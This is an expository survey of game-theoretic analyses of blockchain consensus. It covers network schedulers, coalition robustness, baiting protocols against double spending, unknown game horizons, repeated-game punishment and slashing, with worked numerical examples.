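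A protocol can be incentive-compatible when the game starts from an orderly block tree but not when the tree starts out split between competing blocks. Suppose that in the last disturbed slot 60 of 100 attesters voted for block X, 30 voted for a competing block Y, and 10 saw neither and voted for their common parent. Everyone can now see all the votes. With the proposer boost of 40, the X branch leads by 100 to 30 if the next proposer builds on X, and the Y branch leads by 70 to 60 if it builds on Y. The attesters' fork choice rule will accept the new block in either case, so the proposer can choose which branch to extend. It would not have this choice if the last block had collected all 100 votes.

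Partial synchrony originally assumes that nobody knows when the disturbance will end, but in this treatment the players know that it is over. The treatment also takes the tree as given, so no player has shaped it, although a validator who expects a disturbance might well prepare for it.

Long disturbances need a separate analysis. Pavloff analyses Ethereum's inactivity leak, a rule that gradually reduces the stake of validators who are not voting, until the rest hold two thirds and can finalise blocks again. He found that the rule keeps the chain alive during a network failure but can compromise safety, because if the network splits in two, each half treats the other as inactive and can eventually finalise its own blocks.

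### The network as a player

To study what players do while messages are stuck, the modeller can add the network to the game as an extra player, the scheduler. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, built such a game for asynchronous networks. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026), in *SNARE*, a draft marked as work in progress, give a version for partial synchrony. It proceeds as follows:

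1. The scheduler picks a player and some of the messages that are on their way to it. The player receives exactly those messages.
2. The player acts. It may send messages, reveal a cryptographic key, output a value or stop.
3. The scheduler moves again, and so on until the protocol ends.

The scheduler sees everything, but a player knows only its own input, its keys and private random numbers, the messages it has received and its own past actions. Positions that match in all of these make up one of the player's information sets. The game could not continue if a player stayed silent, so *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) counts a refusal to act as a move, which passes the turn back to the scheduler.

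The network assumption now appears as a limit on how long the scheduler may delay a message. Under partial synchrony, for instance, the scheduler may hold back any message until the unknown moment, after which it must deliver messages within a bounded time. It must also keep giving turns to every player that has not finished.

The scheduler has no payoff, so its behaviour cannot be predicted from incentives. Suppose a player can vote now and earn 2, or wait for a message and earn 3 if the message is late and 1 if it is on time. Waiting is better if the probability of a late message is above one half. Without that probability, the expected payoff from waiting is undefined, and so is the player's best reply.

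One solution is to require that each player's strategy be a best reply to the others' whatever the scheduler does. Fixing the scheduler's strategy leaves an ordinary game with expected payoffs, and the players' strategies must form an equilibrium in every such game. This is called an ex post equilibrium, and in it no player would change its strategy even if it learned in advance how the network would behave. The requirement also covers an attacker who controls the network and times messages to help its accomplices. In the example above, neither voting nor waiting meets the requirement, since each is the worse choice under some scheduler.

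### Coalitions and players with unknown aims

Nash equilibrium only covers deviations by one player at a time. This is too weak for a blockchain, where validators can coordinate in pools and some participants may be Byzantine. (*k*, *t*)-robustness is a stronger condition that must hold even when up to *k* rational players deviate together and up to *t* Byzantine players do anything, including helping them.

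For the exact condition, take any group *K* of at most *k* rational players and any separate group *T* of at most *t* Byzantine players. Let σ be the protocol, φ any joint plan of the group *K*, τ any behaviour of the group *T*, and *s* any strategy of the scheduler. Everyone outside the two groups follows the protocol. The protocol is ε-(*k*, *t*)-robust if at least one member *i* of *K* has

*u*ᵢ(σ, τ, *s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(φ, τ, *s*) − ε,

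where *u*ᵢ is the expected payoff of *i* when *K* plays the first strategy in the brackets. So no plan can raise the payoff of every member by more than ε. In the strong version, no plan can do this for even one member. With ε = 0 the condition is plain (*k*, *t*)-robustness. The small allowance ε is there because a coalition can always try to guess someone's cryptographic key, and has a tiny chance of succeeding.

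Abraham and colleagues also require *t*-immunity, which means that the Byzantine players must not be able to lower the payoff of anyone who follows the protocol. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008) suggest thinking of the *t* Byzantine players as rational players whose payoffs we do not understand. Such players need not be hostile. In the file-sharing network Gnutella, for example, almost 70% of users shared nothing, but the rest shared files even though doing so brought them no benefit and some legal risk.

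Requiring an equilibrium to hold against every scheduler can increase the number of players needed. Abraham and colleagues studied when players can talk among themselves to replace a trusted mediator, who collects everyone's information and tells each player what to do. If the players' payoffs are unknown, *n* players can do this in a synchronous network when *n* > 3*k* + 3*t*, where *k* is the number of rational deviators and *t* the number of Byzantine players. The asynchronous construction needs *n* > 4*k* + 4*t*. With five of each, the minimum rises from 31 players to 41. Accepting a small probability of error brings it back down to 31.

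### Paying members to betray the coalition

Suppose a consensus protocol has 100 participants, of whom 20 are Byzantine and 26 are rational, and the usual quorum of 67 votes. The scheduler splits the 54 honest participants into two groups of 27 by delaying messages between them. The other 46 send the first group votes for one block and the second group votes for a conflicting block. Each block gets 73 votes, so the coalition can spend the same coins twice. The signatures will eventually show who voted for both blocks, but by then the coalition may have taken the money and left.

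Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli do not try to keep rational players out of such a coalition. They pay them to join it and then expose it. Their protocol adds a second phase before any decision counts:

1. The participants run a consensus protocol that leaves evidence. If two groups reach conflicting results, at least 34 participants must have signed both, and their signatures prove it.
2. Everyone places a commitment, an encrypted message that contains either a fingerprint of the result or proof of the fraud. Nobody can yet tell which.
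3. Everyone publishes a list of the first 67 commitments it has received, and then the key to its own.
4. If 67 fingerprints match, the result becomes final. If some commitments contain proof of fraud, the exposed participants lose their deposits. One of those who revealed the fraud, drawn at random, receives a reward instead, and the protocol settles the conflict by a fixed rule.

The encryption is essential because without it, a Byzantine member could watch a rational one claim the reward and then claim it too. The threat of doing so could make betrayal unattractive. With commitments, each member has to decide before it knows what the others have done. The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that the designer wants the players to defect.

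In the example, it takes seven traitors to make the fork fail. With only six, the remaining 40 members and the 27 honest participants still cast 67 votes on each side. A seventh traitor reduces that to 66. The reward must therefore be large enough to attract seven people who know that only one of them will win it and the other six will lose their deposits.

Let each deposit be *L* and the gain from double spending be *G*. At least 34 participants are exposed, and the deposits of the 33 who do not win pay a reward of 33*L*. One of seven traitors expects

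(1/7) · 33*L* − (6/7) · *L* = (27/7) · *L*,

and a member who completes the fork gets at most *G*/26. Betrayal pays more when *L* exceeds about 1% of *G*. For a block worth $10 million, a deposit of $100,000 gives a traitor about $385,700 on average, just above the $384,600 from the fork. The coalition also cannot profit by exposing itself, since its own deposits fund the reward.

The calculation assumes that six other members also betray the coalition. A single traitor cannot stop this fork, so the calculation does not show what a member should do if it expects no one else to betray.

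Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli proved their result for

*n* > max(3*k*/2 + 3*t*, 2(*k* + *t*)).

With *n* = 100 and *t* = 20, the first term limits *k* to 26 and the second to 29, so the protocol tolerates up to 26 rational players. An ordinary quorum protocol could already fork with 14. (Their own example, with seven participants, one rational and two Byzantine, violates the bound because the first term is 7.5.) They also proved that some such bait is necessary once a coalition can cause a fork. For their own protocol, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh explain that this is because, if each member's penalty is capped, a large enough gain from double spending will exceed it.

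Both terms of the bound are meant to ensure that the traitors' commitments reach enough honest participants in time and that nobody can join the traitors late. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh argue that neither term is needed. To complete the fork, the coalition must deliver its members' commitments to both honest groups, and because it cannot read them, it delivers the traitors' commitments too. The draft's only change to the protocol is to ignore the lists of participants whom the signatures have already exposed.

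A different limit then applies, because after the 34 exposed participants have left, the other 66 must agree on who gets the reward, and fewer than a third of them may belong to the coalition. The whole coalition can therefore have at most 55 members, so *k* rises from 26 to 35 and honest participants could be in the minority. In general, the condition becomes *n* > max(3*t*, 9(*k* + *t*)/5). A coalition of 51 or more can also create three conflicting results instead of two, which doubles the gain and so requires larger deposits. The draft is inconsistent about the number of Byzantine players allowed, since one lemma sets a stricter limit than the main theorem while other passages describe that limit as redundant. With *t* = 20, the stricter limit doesn't affect the example.

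The draft's main proposal is to raise the quorum to four fifths. With 101 participants and a quorum of 81, any two quorums share at least 61 participants, more than a coalition of 60 can supply. One extra round of voting with this quorum therefore prevents a final fork without any deposits, whatever the coalition wants. Larger coalitions have to be countered by baiting, which uses deposits below 0.5% of the gain and works against up to 74 members. The higher quorum also increases the risk of a standstill, since 81 out of 101 can be reached with at most 20 participants absent, compared with 33 for a quorum of 67 out of 100.

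### Why a chain is harder to protect than a single decision

TRAP sets the deposit as a fraction of *G*, which works because the content of a single decision is fixed. If a block contains $10 million in payments, a coalition that creates two versions of it can double-spend at most $10 million. But a blockchain makes a series of decisions, and while the scheduler keeps the honest groups apart, the coalition can extend both branches and double-spend more coins with every new block. If the fork lasts ten blocks of the same size, the rational members in the example gain $3.8 million each, so none of them would take the $385,700 bait instead.

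Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues (2025), in *CoBRA*, raise this objection and ask what a protocol for a whole chain can achieve. Their rational validators care only about rewards minus penalties. They disregard the cost of running a validator because the ordinary rewards more than cover it. They may collude with one another and with Byzantine validators, but they ignore promises and count only gains that the ledger guarantees, such as a bribe that a program on the blockchain pays out automatically. They break the rules only if doing so earns them strictly more. The users who receive payments are "silent", meaning that they accept a block when they see a certificate with enough votes, without communicating with one another.

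Avarikioti and colleagues obtained two impossibility results for protocols that decide by quorum. Under partial synchrony, such a protocol fails once Byzantine and rational validators together make up one third of the total. For example, if 33 of 100 validators are Byzantine, the quorum can be at most 67, because the chain must be able to reach it without them. If one of the remaining validators is rational and the 66 honest ones are split into two groups of 33, each group can form a quorum of 67 with the rational validator and the 33 Byzantine ones. The rational validator can therefore help to certify two conflicting blocks.

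The threat of losing its stake may not deter a rational validator from attacking, because it can withdraw the stake before evidence of the attack arrives. Validators must be able to withdraw eventually, and under partial synchrony a message can take longer than any waiting period the designer chooses. Honest validators cannot tell an attack from a slow network, so they cannot stop the withdrawal in time.

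With fewer Byzantine validators, several rational ones have to cooperate. Avarikioti and colleagues proved that even then, baiting does not protect a protocol with a two-thirds quorum unless something limits the rewards or the amount of coins available for double spending. The one-third limit depends on the size of the quorum. If only 20 of 100 validators are Byzantine, a quorum of 80 prevents forks with up to 39 rational validators, provided the rewards are enough to make them vote. This remedy is nearly the same as the four-fifths quorum in SNARE, and a longer chain does not weaken it because it depends on counting votes rather than on the size of a reward.

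The second impossibility result concerns synchronous networks and coalitions of more than two thirds. With a quorum of 67, a coalition of 67 can produce certificates without any honest validator, and a silent user has no way of noticing. (The theorem as printed states a different condition, that the coalition is at least as large as the honest group. This would put the limit at one half and rule out the protocol that the same paper goes on to present. The two-thirds figure in the abstract and the surrounding text fits the argument.)

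Between one third and two thirds, synchrony matters because evidence of fraud reaches everyone within a known time Δ*. Locking stake for more than twice that long stops the culprits from escaping the penalty. To keep the gain from fraud below the penalty, CoBRA also limits the value of the payments that become final within any period of length Δ*. This limit normally equals the stake *D* of one validator.

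The worst case shows why this is enough. Suppose 33 Byzantine and 33 rational validators out of 100 collude. They need one honest vote for a quorum, so they can create 34 branches, one for each honest validator. Each branch can finalise payments worth *D*. One set of payments is legitimate, and the other 33 are double spends worth 33*D* in total. If the Byzantine validators leave all 33*D* to the rational ones, each rational validator gains *D* but loses its stake of *D*. It makes no net gain, and by assumption a rational validator follows the rules in that case.

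CoBRA lifts its limit on payments when more than about five sixths of the validators have signed a block, since no second branch can then get as many signatures. More than 99% of a million consecutive blocks on Cosmos, another proof-of-stake network, passed this threshold, so the limit would rarely have applied there. The longest period below the threshold lasted 147 blocks, about 15 minutes. At Cosmos's median daily volume, payments worth about $180,000 would fall into such a period, less than the smallest validator stake of about $470,000.

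In CoBRA, Avarikioti and colleagues require only that no rational validator can gain by causing a fork or by keeping a transaction out forever. This is weaker than incentive compatibility, because a rational validator may still take a bribe to leave out a transaction temporarily if the bribe exceeds the fee.

### Putting probabilities on the network

Even when the network is perfectly reliable, there may be no ex post equilibrium, meaning one that holds whatever course events take. Halpern and Vilaça (2020), in *Rational Consensus*, studied *n* agents who must agree on 0 or 1. Messages always arrive in the round they are sent, and the only faults are crashes. Every agent prefers its own value to the other, and either value to no agreement. The protocol must never choose a value that nobody proposed, and it must be fair, meaning that each agent that does not crash has at least a 1/*n* chance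 that its value is chosen. Halpern and Vilaça proved that no such protocol is an ex post equilibrium if even one agent may crash.

For the proof, suppose one agent, Ann, prefers 1 and all the others prefer 0. If Ann crashes before sending anything, nobody else knows that a 1 existed, and the others must choose 0. If she crashes only after the decision, fairness requires that 1 have some chance of being chosen. Now suppose she sends one more message each time before she crashes. At some point a single extra message, say to Bob, raises the chance of 1 from zero to something positive. Bob prefers 0. If he pretends that this message never came, the others cannot distinguish this case from the one in which Ann crashed before sending it, so they choose 0 for certain.

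Bob's lie biases the result in his favor, although the agents still agree. A protocol that handles crashes correctly can therefore give a rational agent a reason to fake one. But Bob has to know that he is in exactly this situation, and the ex post condition assumes that he does.

Halpern and Vilaça therefore put a probability distribution on which agents crash, when they crash, and what each agent prefers. With suitable distributions, an equilibrium exists for up to *f* crashes, as long as *f* + 1 < *n*. Their protocol picks one agent at random and adopts its value. The agents share the random numbers in pieces so that none of them can work out the result in time to influence it. An agent that notices an inconsistency blocks agreement, and failing to agree is the outcome all agents like least. The distribution must treat agents alike and make it likely that what one agent knows reaches some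 surviving agent. When ten agents are not known to have crashed, the chance that this information reaches no surviving agent may be at most 5%.

A simpler protocol in the same paper shows why an agent needs a probability distribution over crashes to decide whether to fake one. By faking a crash, an agent can sometimes keep another agent's value out of the draw, so that its own value is chosen with probability 1/9 instead of 1/10. But if *f* other agents really crash, the others count one crash too many and the agreement fails. Suppose the agent's payoff is 2 for its own value, 1 for another value and 0 for no agreement. Faking a crash then raises its expected payoff if a crash that helps the agent is more than 180 times as likely as *f* real ones.

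The positive result is hard to apply to a large blockchain. *Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model* (2017), which discusses an earlier version of this work, points out that such protocols require every working agent to message all the others. With a million validators, that would take about a trillion messages per round.

Message delays can be modeled the same way. In a model with random latency, chance draws each message's delay, and the players know the distribution but not the draw. A proposer does not know whether its block will reach the attesters in time, and an attester that has received nothing by second 4 of the slot cannot tell whether the block is late or does not exist. The analysis can again use ordinary expected payoffs and Nash equilibrium, which makes random latency the natural assumption for models in which proposers choose when to publish.

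It also brings back accidental delays, which the zero-latency assumption had ruled out. Suppose that 10% of proposers delay their blocks on purpose and always miss the deadline, and that 2% of the other blocks miss it because of the network. Of every 1,000 blocks, 100 are then late by choice and 18 by accident. Punishing late blocks would therefore penalize an innocent proposer about 15% of the time, and a player deciding whether to deviate knows that it can blame the network.

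However, the prediction depends on the assumed distribution of delays. Abraham and colleagues note that Nash equilibrium would apply "without difficulty" if one assumed such a distribution, but that this uncertainty is notoriously hard to quantify. A distribution estimated under normal conditions may also be wrong during an attack, when someone deliberately delays messages.

The worst case may be too pessimistic, however, when nobody controls the network. A scheduler can make every fork succeed by splitting the honest validators into the right groups, but random delays would split them that way only sometimes. Avarikioti and colleagues leave models with random delays to future work, but say that the expected gain from an attack in such models must be smaller than the stake the attacker loses. If a successful fork brings a validator five times its stake, and the validator loses its stake whether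 or not the fork succeeds, the attack is unprofitable if its chance of success is below one fifth.

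## What follows from not knowing when the game ends?

A validator that weighs a gain now against a loss later has to ask whether the game will last long enough for the loss to arrive. Modellers treat the length of the game, its horizon, in four ways:

- The game lasts a fixed number of slots, and everyone knows the number.
- The game lasts a fixed number of slots, and the players do not know the number.
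- After each slot, the game continues with the same probability and otherwise stops.
- The game never ends.

The choice matters most when all players would be better off if everyone followed the protocol, but each could gain a little by deviating. Suppose two operators meet in every round and simultaneously decide whether to comply. If both comply, each earns 1. If one deviates alone, it earns 1.2 and the other earns 0.7. If both deviate, each earns 0.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each operator earns 0.2 more by deviating, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both deviate than when both comply.

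### Counting back from the last round

If the operators play ten rounds and both know it, both deviate in the tenth because neither can be punished later. In the ninth, both know that they will deviate in the tenth whatever they do now, so they deviate there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first round, so each operator earns 9 in total instead of 10. Game theorists call this method backward induction, and it shows that the operators would also deviate in every round of a million-round game if they knew its length.

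The result does not depend on ruling out empty threats. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that both players deviate in every round of every Nash equilibrium when the game has a known end. If anyone ever complied, a player complying in the last such round could gain 0.2 by deviating and would lose nothing afterwards, since both players deviate in all later rounds anyway.

Backward induction also works when the players change from slot to slot. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) applies it to an Ethereum game with a known number of slots, where an adversary sets a rule for proposers and attesters. The proof starts with the attesters of the last slot, moves on to that slot's proposer, and works back to the first slot. In the resulting subgame-perfect equilibrium, every independent proposer and attester follows the adversary's rule.

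Cooperation unravels in the prisoner's dilemma because the last round can end in only one way. Suppose the operators also vote for one of two branches in each round, at the same time as they decide whether to comply. If they vote for the same branch, each earns an extra 1 on branch X or 0.7 on branch Y. If they split, neither earns anything extra. In the tenth round both still deviate, but they may agree on either X or Y, and neither would gain by switching its vote alone. They can therefore plan to comply for nine rounds and vote for X throughout, but to deviate and vote for Y from then on if anyone deviates early. An operator that deviates in the ninth round gains 0.2 but loses 0.3 in the tenth. Under this plan, the operators comply in nine of the ten rounds even though both know when the game ends.

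Benoit and Krishna proved the general result in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985). If the one-round game has several equilibria and every player prefers some of them to others, a long enough game with a known end can support almost any average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure alone. (With more than two players, the theorem needs a further technical condition.)

This exception matters for blockchains because Ethereum's attesters, like the miners in Biais and colleagues' model, try to vote with the majority, and that game has several equilibria. The attesters may not care which branch wins, but a proposer with a block on one of them does. Later attesters can therefore punish a proposer who will never move again by settling on the other branch. They can just as well ignore how the proposer behaved, so compliance is possible but not guaranteed when the end is known.

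### What "unknown" leaves out

In some blockchain models, the players don't know how many rounds the game has, so they can't tell which round is the last. Azouvi, McCorry and Meiklejohn (2018), in *Betting on Blockchain Consensus with Fantômette*, designed a proof-of-stake protocol and analysed it as a game between Byzantine, altruistic and rational players. They say that the game is infinite in theory, but they give it a finite length *T* that the players do not know.

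In Fantômette, each new block is a bet on one parent block, and it also lists the other recent blocks its creator has seen. The protocol settles all payoffs at time *T*, using the largest part of the block graph that more than half of the players agree on. A block on the winning chain earns a reward for each block it lists. The protocol fines players for creating blocks that are poorly connected to the rest, and fines them more for failing to acknowledge one of their own earlier blocks. In the simulations, the reward was 1 per listed block and the fines were 6 and 10.

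Azouvi and colleagues argue that following these rules is close to a robust equilibrium when up to a third of the players are rational and up to a quarter are Byzantine. A third of the players can still gain by colluding and secretly trying different blocks to improve their chances of being drawn as leader again. This raises their expected run of consecutive blocks from 0.39 to 0.42, or about 8%, which is within the theorem's 10% limit.

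The unknown length does no harm in this argument, because it hardly uses the future. Betting on a weaker branch or publishing late lowers the expected reward of the block in question, and that is enough to deter a single player, however long the game lasts. (The simulation needed a definite length and used 5,000 slots.)

The omission matters when players comply only for the sake of later rounds. Calling the length unknown does not specify how likely each length is, and without those probabilities the expected payoff is undefined, as it was for the scheduler that delays messages. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an unknown length is therefore consistent with both deviation and compliance. If a strategy has to be a best reply for every possible length, both operators deviate, because the game might last only one round. If they instead believe that another round is almost certain, they may comply.

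Pavloff and colleagues also state that the number of slots is "unknown to the players" and give no distribution. In their Ethereum game, whether a block is canonical is settled only after the last slot, so the length can decide who gets paid. Suppose two branches are 50 votes apart, 100 attesters per slot follow the protocol, and the proposer boost is worth 60 votes. (Ethereum's boost of 40 would be too small to close the gap.) A proposer can put its block on the trailing branch. The boost makes that block the head, and the attesters' 100 votes then put the branch 50 ahead. The next proposer can do the same with the other branch. A proposer that builds on the head instead ends the contest, because its branch is then 150 votes ahead.

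Let building on the head earn 1 for certain. Switching branches makes an extra slot's fees and votes available, so let it earn 1.8 if the block survives and nothing otherwise. If everyone knows the length, we can count back:

1. The last proposer switches, since nobody can undo its move.
2. The proposer before it therefore builds on the head, because a block on the other branch would be lost.
3. The proposer before that can safely switch, because its successor will build on its block.

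The pattern alternates back to the first slot, so the first proposer switches in a game of nine slots and builds on the head in a game of ten.

Pavloff and colleagues avoid this dependence by giving each block an even chance of surviving when all proposers keep switching. In effect, they assume, without stating it in the model, that odd and even lengths are equally likely. In the example, a proposer who expects the others to keep switching would then earn 0.9 on average by switching too, so it builds on the head.

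Pavloff concludes that the switching in such a contest must stop, since fees cannot fall for ever, but this requires a sufficiently long game. With the even chance and attesters who follow the protocol, switching pays only if the fees of the slot before last exceed those of the last slot by about half of what a proposer earns from one slot's votes. If fees start at ten times that income, they can fall by about half of it 19 times in a row, so a game of fifteen slots might end before anyone returns to the protocol.

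### How little has to be unknown

Economists have studied unknown endings by specifying exactly what each player knows about the game's length. In *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Neyman (1999) proved that a tiny amount of uncertainty about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. His players always know the length to within a fixed margin, and with probability close to 1 they know it exactly. But the length is not common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

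Backward induction needs another of these layers for each round it moves back from the end. To deviate in the last round, a player needs to know only that the round is the last. To deviate in the round before, it must also know that the other player knows which round is last. In Neyman's game, the players have only enough layers to carry the induction back through a small fraction of the rounds. Neyman also proved that, whichever one-round game is repeated, almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can then arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

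*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) tested a simple version of this idea. One player received the true number of rounds as a signal, and the other received a number that was five too low. In a 25-round game, the signals are 25 and 20. The player who sees 20 knows that the game lasts either 20 or 25 rounds, and learns that it lasts 25 when round 21 begins. The player who sees 25 cannot tell whether the game lasts 25 or 30 rounds.

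With the payoffs used above, the better-informed player still complies in round 24. Complying and then deviating in the last round earns 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, while deviating in both rounds earns 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, because the other player retaliates. The other player complies even in round 25 if it thinks five more rounds are likely enough. So cooperation up to the second-to-last round is a subgame-perfect outcome, but so is deviation from the start. In the experiment, many players cooperated.

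*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. These players can sustain cooperation even if their deadlines are so strongly correlated that the end is almost common knowledge.

These results help models with an unknown horizon, because very little uncertainty about the game's length is enough to prevent unravelling. But once the length is slightly uncertain, compliance and deviation can both be equilibria, and the model must specify the players' beliefs before anyone can check which strategies are best replies.

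### A constant chance of another round

The simplest belief players can hold is that the game continues after each round with a fixed probability δ. It then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and the distribution of remaining rounds is the same however long the game has already lasted. Players never know which round will be the last, so they can't use backward induction, which starts from a known last round.

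An infinite game in which players discount later payoffs leads to the same formulas. If a coin in the next round is worth 0.99 of a coin now and the game continues with probability 0.95, the discount factor, also written δ, is the product of the two, about 0.94.

Suppose both operators use a trigger strategy: comply until someone deviates, then deviate for ever. Complying throughout is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

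Deviating now earns 1.2, followed by 0.9 in every later round:

1.2 + 0.9δ/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as deviating when 1 ≥ 1.2(1 − δ) + 0.9δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. In general, if deviating gains *g* once and loses *l* in each later round, the discount factor must be at least *g*/(*g* + *l*), which here is 0.2/0.3.

| Discount factor | Value of complying | Value of deviating |
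|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 18.3 |

The threat is credible because, once both operators expect deviation, deviating is each one's best reply.

But always deviating is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor. The folk theorem of repeated games generalises this. If players are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. Repetition therefore makes honest behaviour one possible equilibrium among many, and it can support collusion against the protocol in the same way.

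In some infinite games, there is no discount factor and players care only about their long-run average payoff. Eyal and Sirer's mining pool, for example, maximises its long-run share of the blocks. A one-off gain of any size has no effect on a long-run average, so the players are as patient as possible by assumption.

An infinite game also need not be a repeated game between the same players. *Time is Money* (2023) models Ethereum with an infinite horizon, so another slot always follows, but each slot has its own proposer and attesters, and a given proposer need not return. In one equilibrium of the model, attesters enforce a publication schedule and no proposer gains by departing from it.

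### Who comes back?

The patience condition applies between a player's consecutive turns, so the modeller has to decide who counts as a player. The 139-day wait between turns as proposer applies only to someone who runs one validator out of a million. An operator with a tenth of the stake runs 100,000 validators and proposes every two minutes on average. The largest staking pool, Lido, held 27.8% of the stake on 23 October 2024, according to *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*. Lido spreads its validators over many operators, and if they acted together as a single player, that player would propose every 43 seconds on average.

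In the example, two punished turns cancel the gain from deviating once:

| Player | Average time between turns | Two punished turns take |
|---|---|---|
| One validator in a million | 139 days | 278 days |
| Operator with 10% of the stake | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Pool with 27.8% of the stake | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

Even the single validator is patient enough, in the narrow sense that it values its next payment at more than the required two thirds of the same payment today. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a payment 139 days from now is worth 98% as much as one made today. The validator would be too impatient only if it also thought it had about a one in three chance of leaving before its next turn.

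Punishing it is harder, because under the trigger strategy a single accidental delay would make everyone deviate forever. Pavloff and colleagues cite measurements that place 98% of Ethereum blocks within the first four seconds of their slot. If the other 2% triggered the punishment, cooperation would collapse after an average of 50 slots, or ten minutes.

Under a milder plan, attesters would punish only the culprit, by refusing to vote for its next block. Each attester would refuse if it expected the others to. But they would have to remember the culprit for months, and in that time it could withdraw its stake and return as a new validator.

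Pavloff and colleagues leave all this out by assuming that each validator acts exactly once. A validator then has no later turns to lose, so only what happens to its current block or vote can deter it from misbehaving. The assumption is reasonable for someone who runs a single validator, but for a large operator it removes both the fear of retaliation and the chance to plan across several slots.

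### Punishment by code

A protocol can also carry out the punishment itself, so no player has to find punishing worthwhile. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, Qazi (2026), of the investment firm Volt Capital, studies networks that pay outsiders for services such as storage or wireless coverage. Qazi models each provider as a long-lived player with a discount factor δ. In every period the provider either does the full work or cuts corners, and an audit returns a pass or a fail. After a fail, the protocol automatically takes part of the provider's deposit and puts the provider on probation, during which it earns less.

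Suppose cutting corners saves 4 per period and raises the chance of failing the audit from 5% to 25%. A fail must then cost the provider at least 4/0.2 = 20. Qazi calls the largest such number, over all profitable ways of deviating and all conditions, the deterrence ratio Γ. Full work is the best choice in every situation exactly when

deposit lost + δ · (future income lost) ≥ Γ.

The future income lost is the difference between passing and failing, in the situation where that difference is smallest. (The theorem also assumes that an audit failure is more likely after any profitable deviation, that no costlier conduct makes failure less likely, and that providers want to stay.)

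In a single-period game, the second term disappears and the deposit alone has to cover Γ. With Γ = 20 and a deposit of at most 10, no such protocol works. In the repeated game with δ = 0.95, Qazi's numerical example makes up the missing 10 by paying providers 13.5 per period on probation and about 24 in good standing. The difference of about 10.5 is worth about 10 when discounted by one period. If providers were less patient, with δ = 0.5, the difference would have to be 20.

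A longer probation does not necessarily deter cheating better. If every stage pays the same, passing the next audit does not immediately raise the pay of a provider at the bottom, who must also wait longer to return to good pay. Qazi finds that a single stage of probation deters cheating at the lowest cost.

The prospect of losing future income deters a provider from misbehaving only if it cannot escape its record by starting again under a new identity. Qazi therefore assumes that starting again costs at least as much as the provider would gain by leaving probation. Locking the old deposit for a while after a withdrawal request raises this cost, but also makes the network less attractive to honest newcomers.

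### Collusion in an endless game

Repeating the game can help attackers as well as the protocol. Naderi and Gramoli (*STAKE*, 2026) start from TRAP, which pays members of a coalition to betray it but covers only one decision. They name the folk theorem as the obstacle to repeating TRAP, since players who learn from earlier rounds may behave differently from players who meet once.

Their protocol requires each participant to deposit an amount *s* in proportion to its freely spendable coins, ℓ. If *f* Byzantine and *k* rational members attempt a double spend, traitors share the deposits of the exposed attackers and get their own back. If all *k* betray, each receives *fs*/*k*. A member who stays loyal gains ℓ if the attack succeeds but loses its deposit. The attack requires cutting the network in two places, each with probability *p*, so it succeeds with probability *p*². Leaving out the small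 chance of three or more branches, betrayal pays more when

*s*/ℓ > *p*² · *k*/(*f* + *k*).

With 99 participants, of whom 32 are Byzantine and 33 rational, each holding $1 million in spendable coins, and *p* = 0.1, a deposit of $5,100 is just enough. A traitor earns about $4,950, while a loyal member gains $10,000 on average but loses $5,100, for a net gain of $4,900. If the Byzantine members give their profits to the rational ones as bribes, the condition becomes *s*/ℓ > *p*², and the required deposit rises to $10,000.

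Naderi and Gramoli conclude that the protocol needs only slightly more than a third of the participants to be honest, even in the infinitely repeated game. They argue that betrayal is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do, and that all members earn more by betraying together than by colluding.

Dominance alone would not rule out collusion. Deviating is also dominant in each round of the prisoner's dilemma, yet patient players can sustain cooperation, and patient attackers could sustain collusion in the same way. The payoff comparison has to rule out this collusion, but it covers only one attack at a time. The condition contains no discount factor and assigns no penalty to betrayal, although traitors must sit out a number of rounds.

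The comparison also assumes that enough members betray, 17 in the example. If fewer do, the evidence may not reach enough honest participants in time. Dominance requires betrayal to be best even when everyone else colludes, and the formula does not show this. The small deposits also depend on network cuts being rare. Against a scheduler that always succeeds, *p* is 1, and with bribes the deposit would have to exceed all of a participant's spendable coins.

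### Leaving before the penalty

Deposits deter only if the penalty arrives while the stake is still there. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, examine slashing, the automatic confiscation of the stake of a validator that signs conflicting blocks. The usual argument is that slashing stops validators from even looking for accomplices, because they would have to commit a punishable offence to find out who would join. Chung and Liu-Zhang model this search as a game with the following assumptions:

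- Each validator is either honest or rational and knows only its own type. No probabilities are attached to the types.
- The set of validators stays fixed for a period, and stake can leave at the end of it.
- The game stops at a publicly known time *T*, late enough for withdrawals to finish. Nothing after *T* affects payoffs.
- A successful attack brings each member of the coalition a gain ε. A member that is slashed, or that has not withdrawn by *T*, loses its whole stake.
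- Above a certain share of voting power, a coalition can both finalise conflicting blocks and keep penalties from taking effect.

They prove that an ex post equilibrium exists in which rational validators first find out, without risk, whether they are numerous enough. If they fall short of the required share, nothing happens and everyone earns 0. If they reach it, the attack succeeds, nobody loses any stake, and each member earns ε. The theorem holds for any positive ε, however small compared with the stake, so a larger stake does not make the chain safer against such a coalition.

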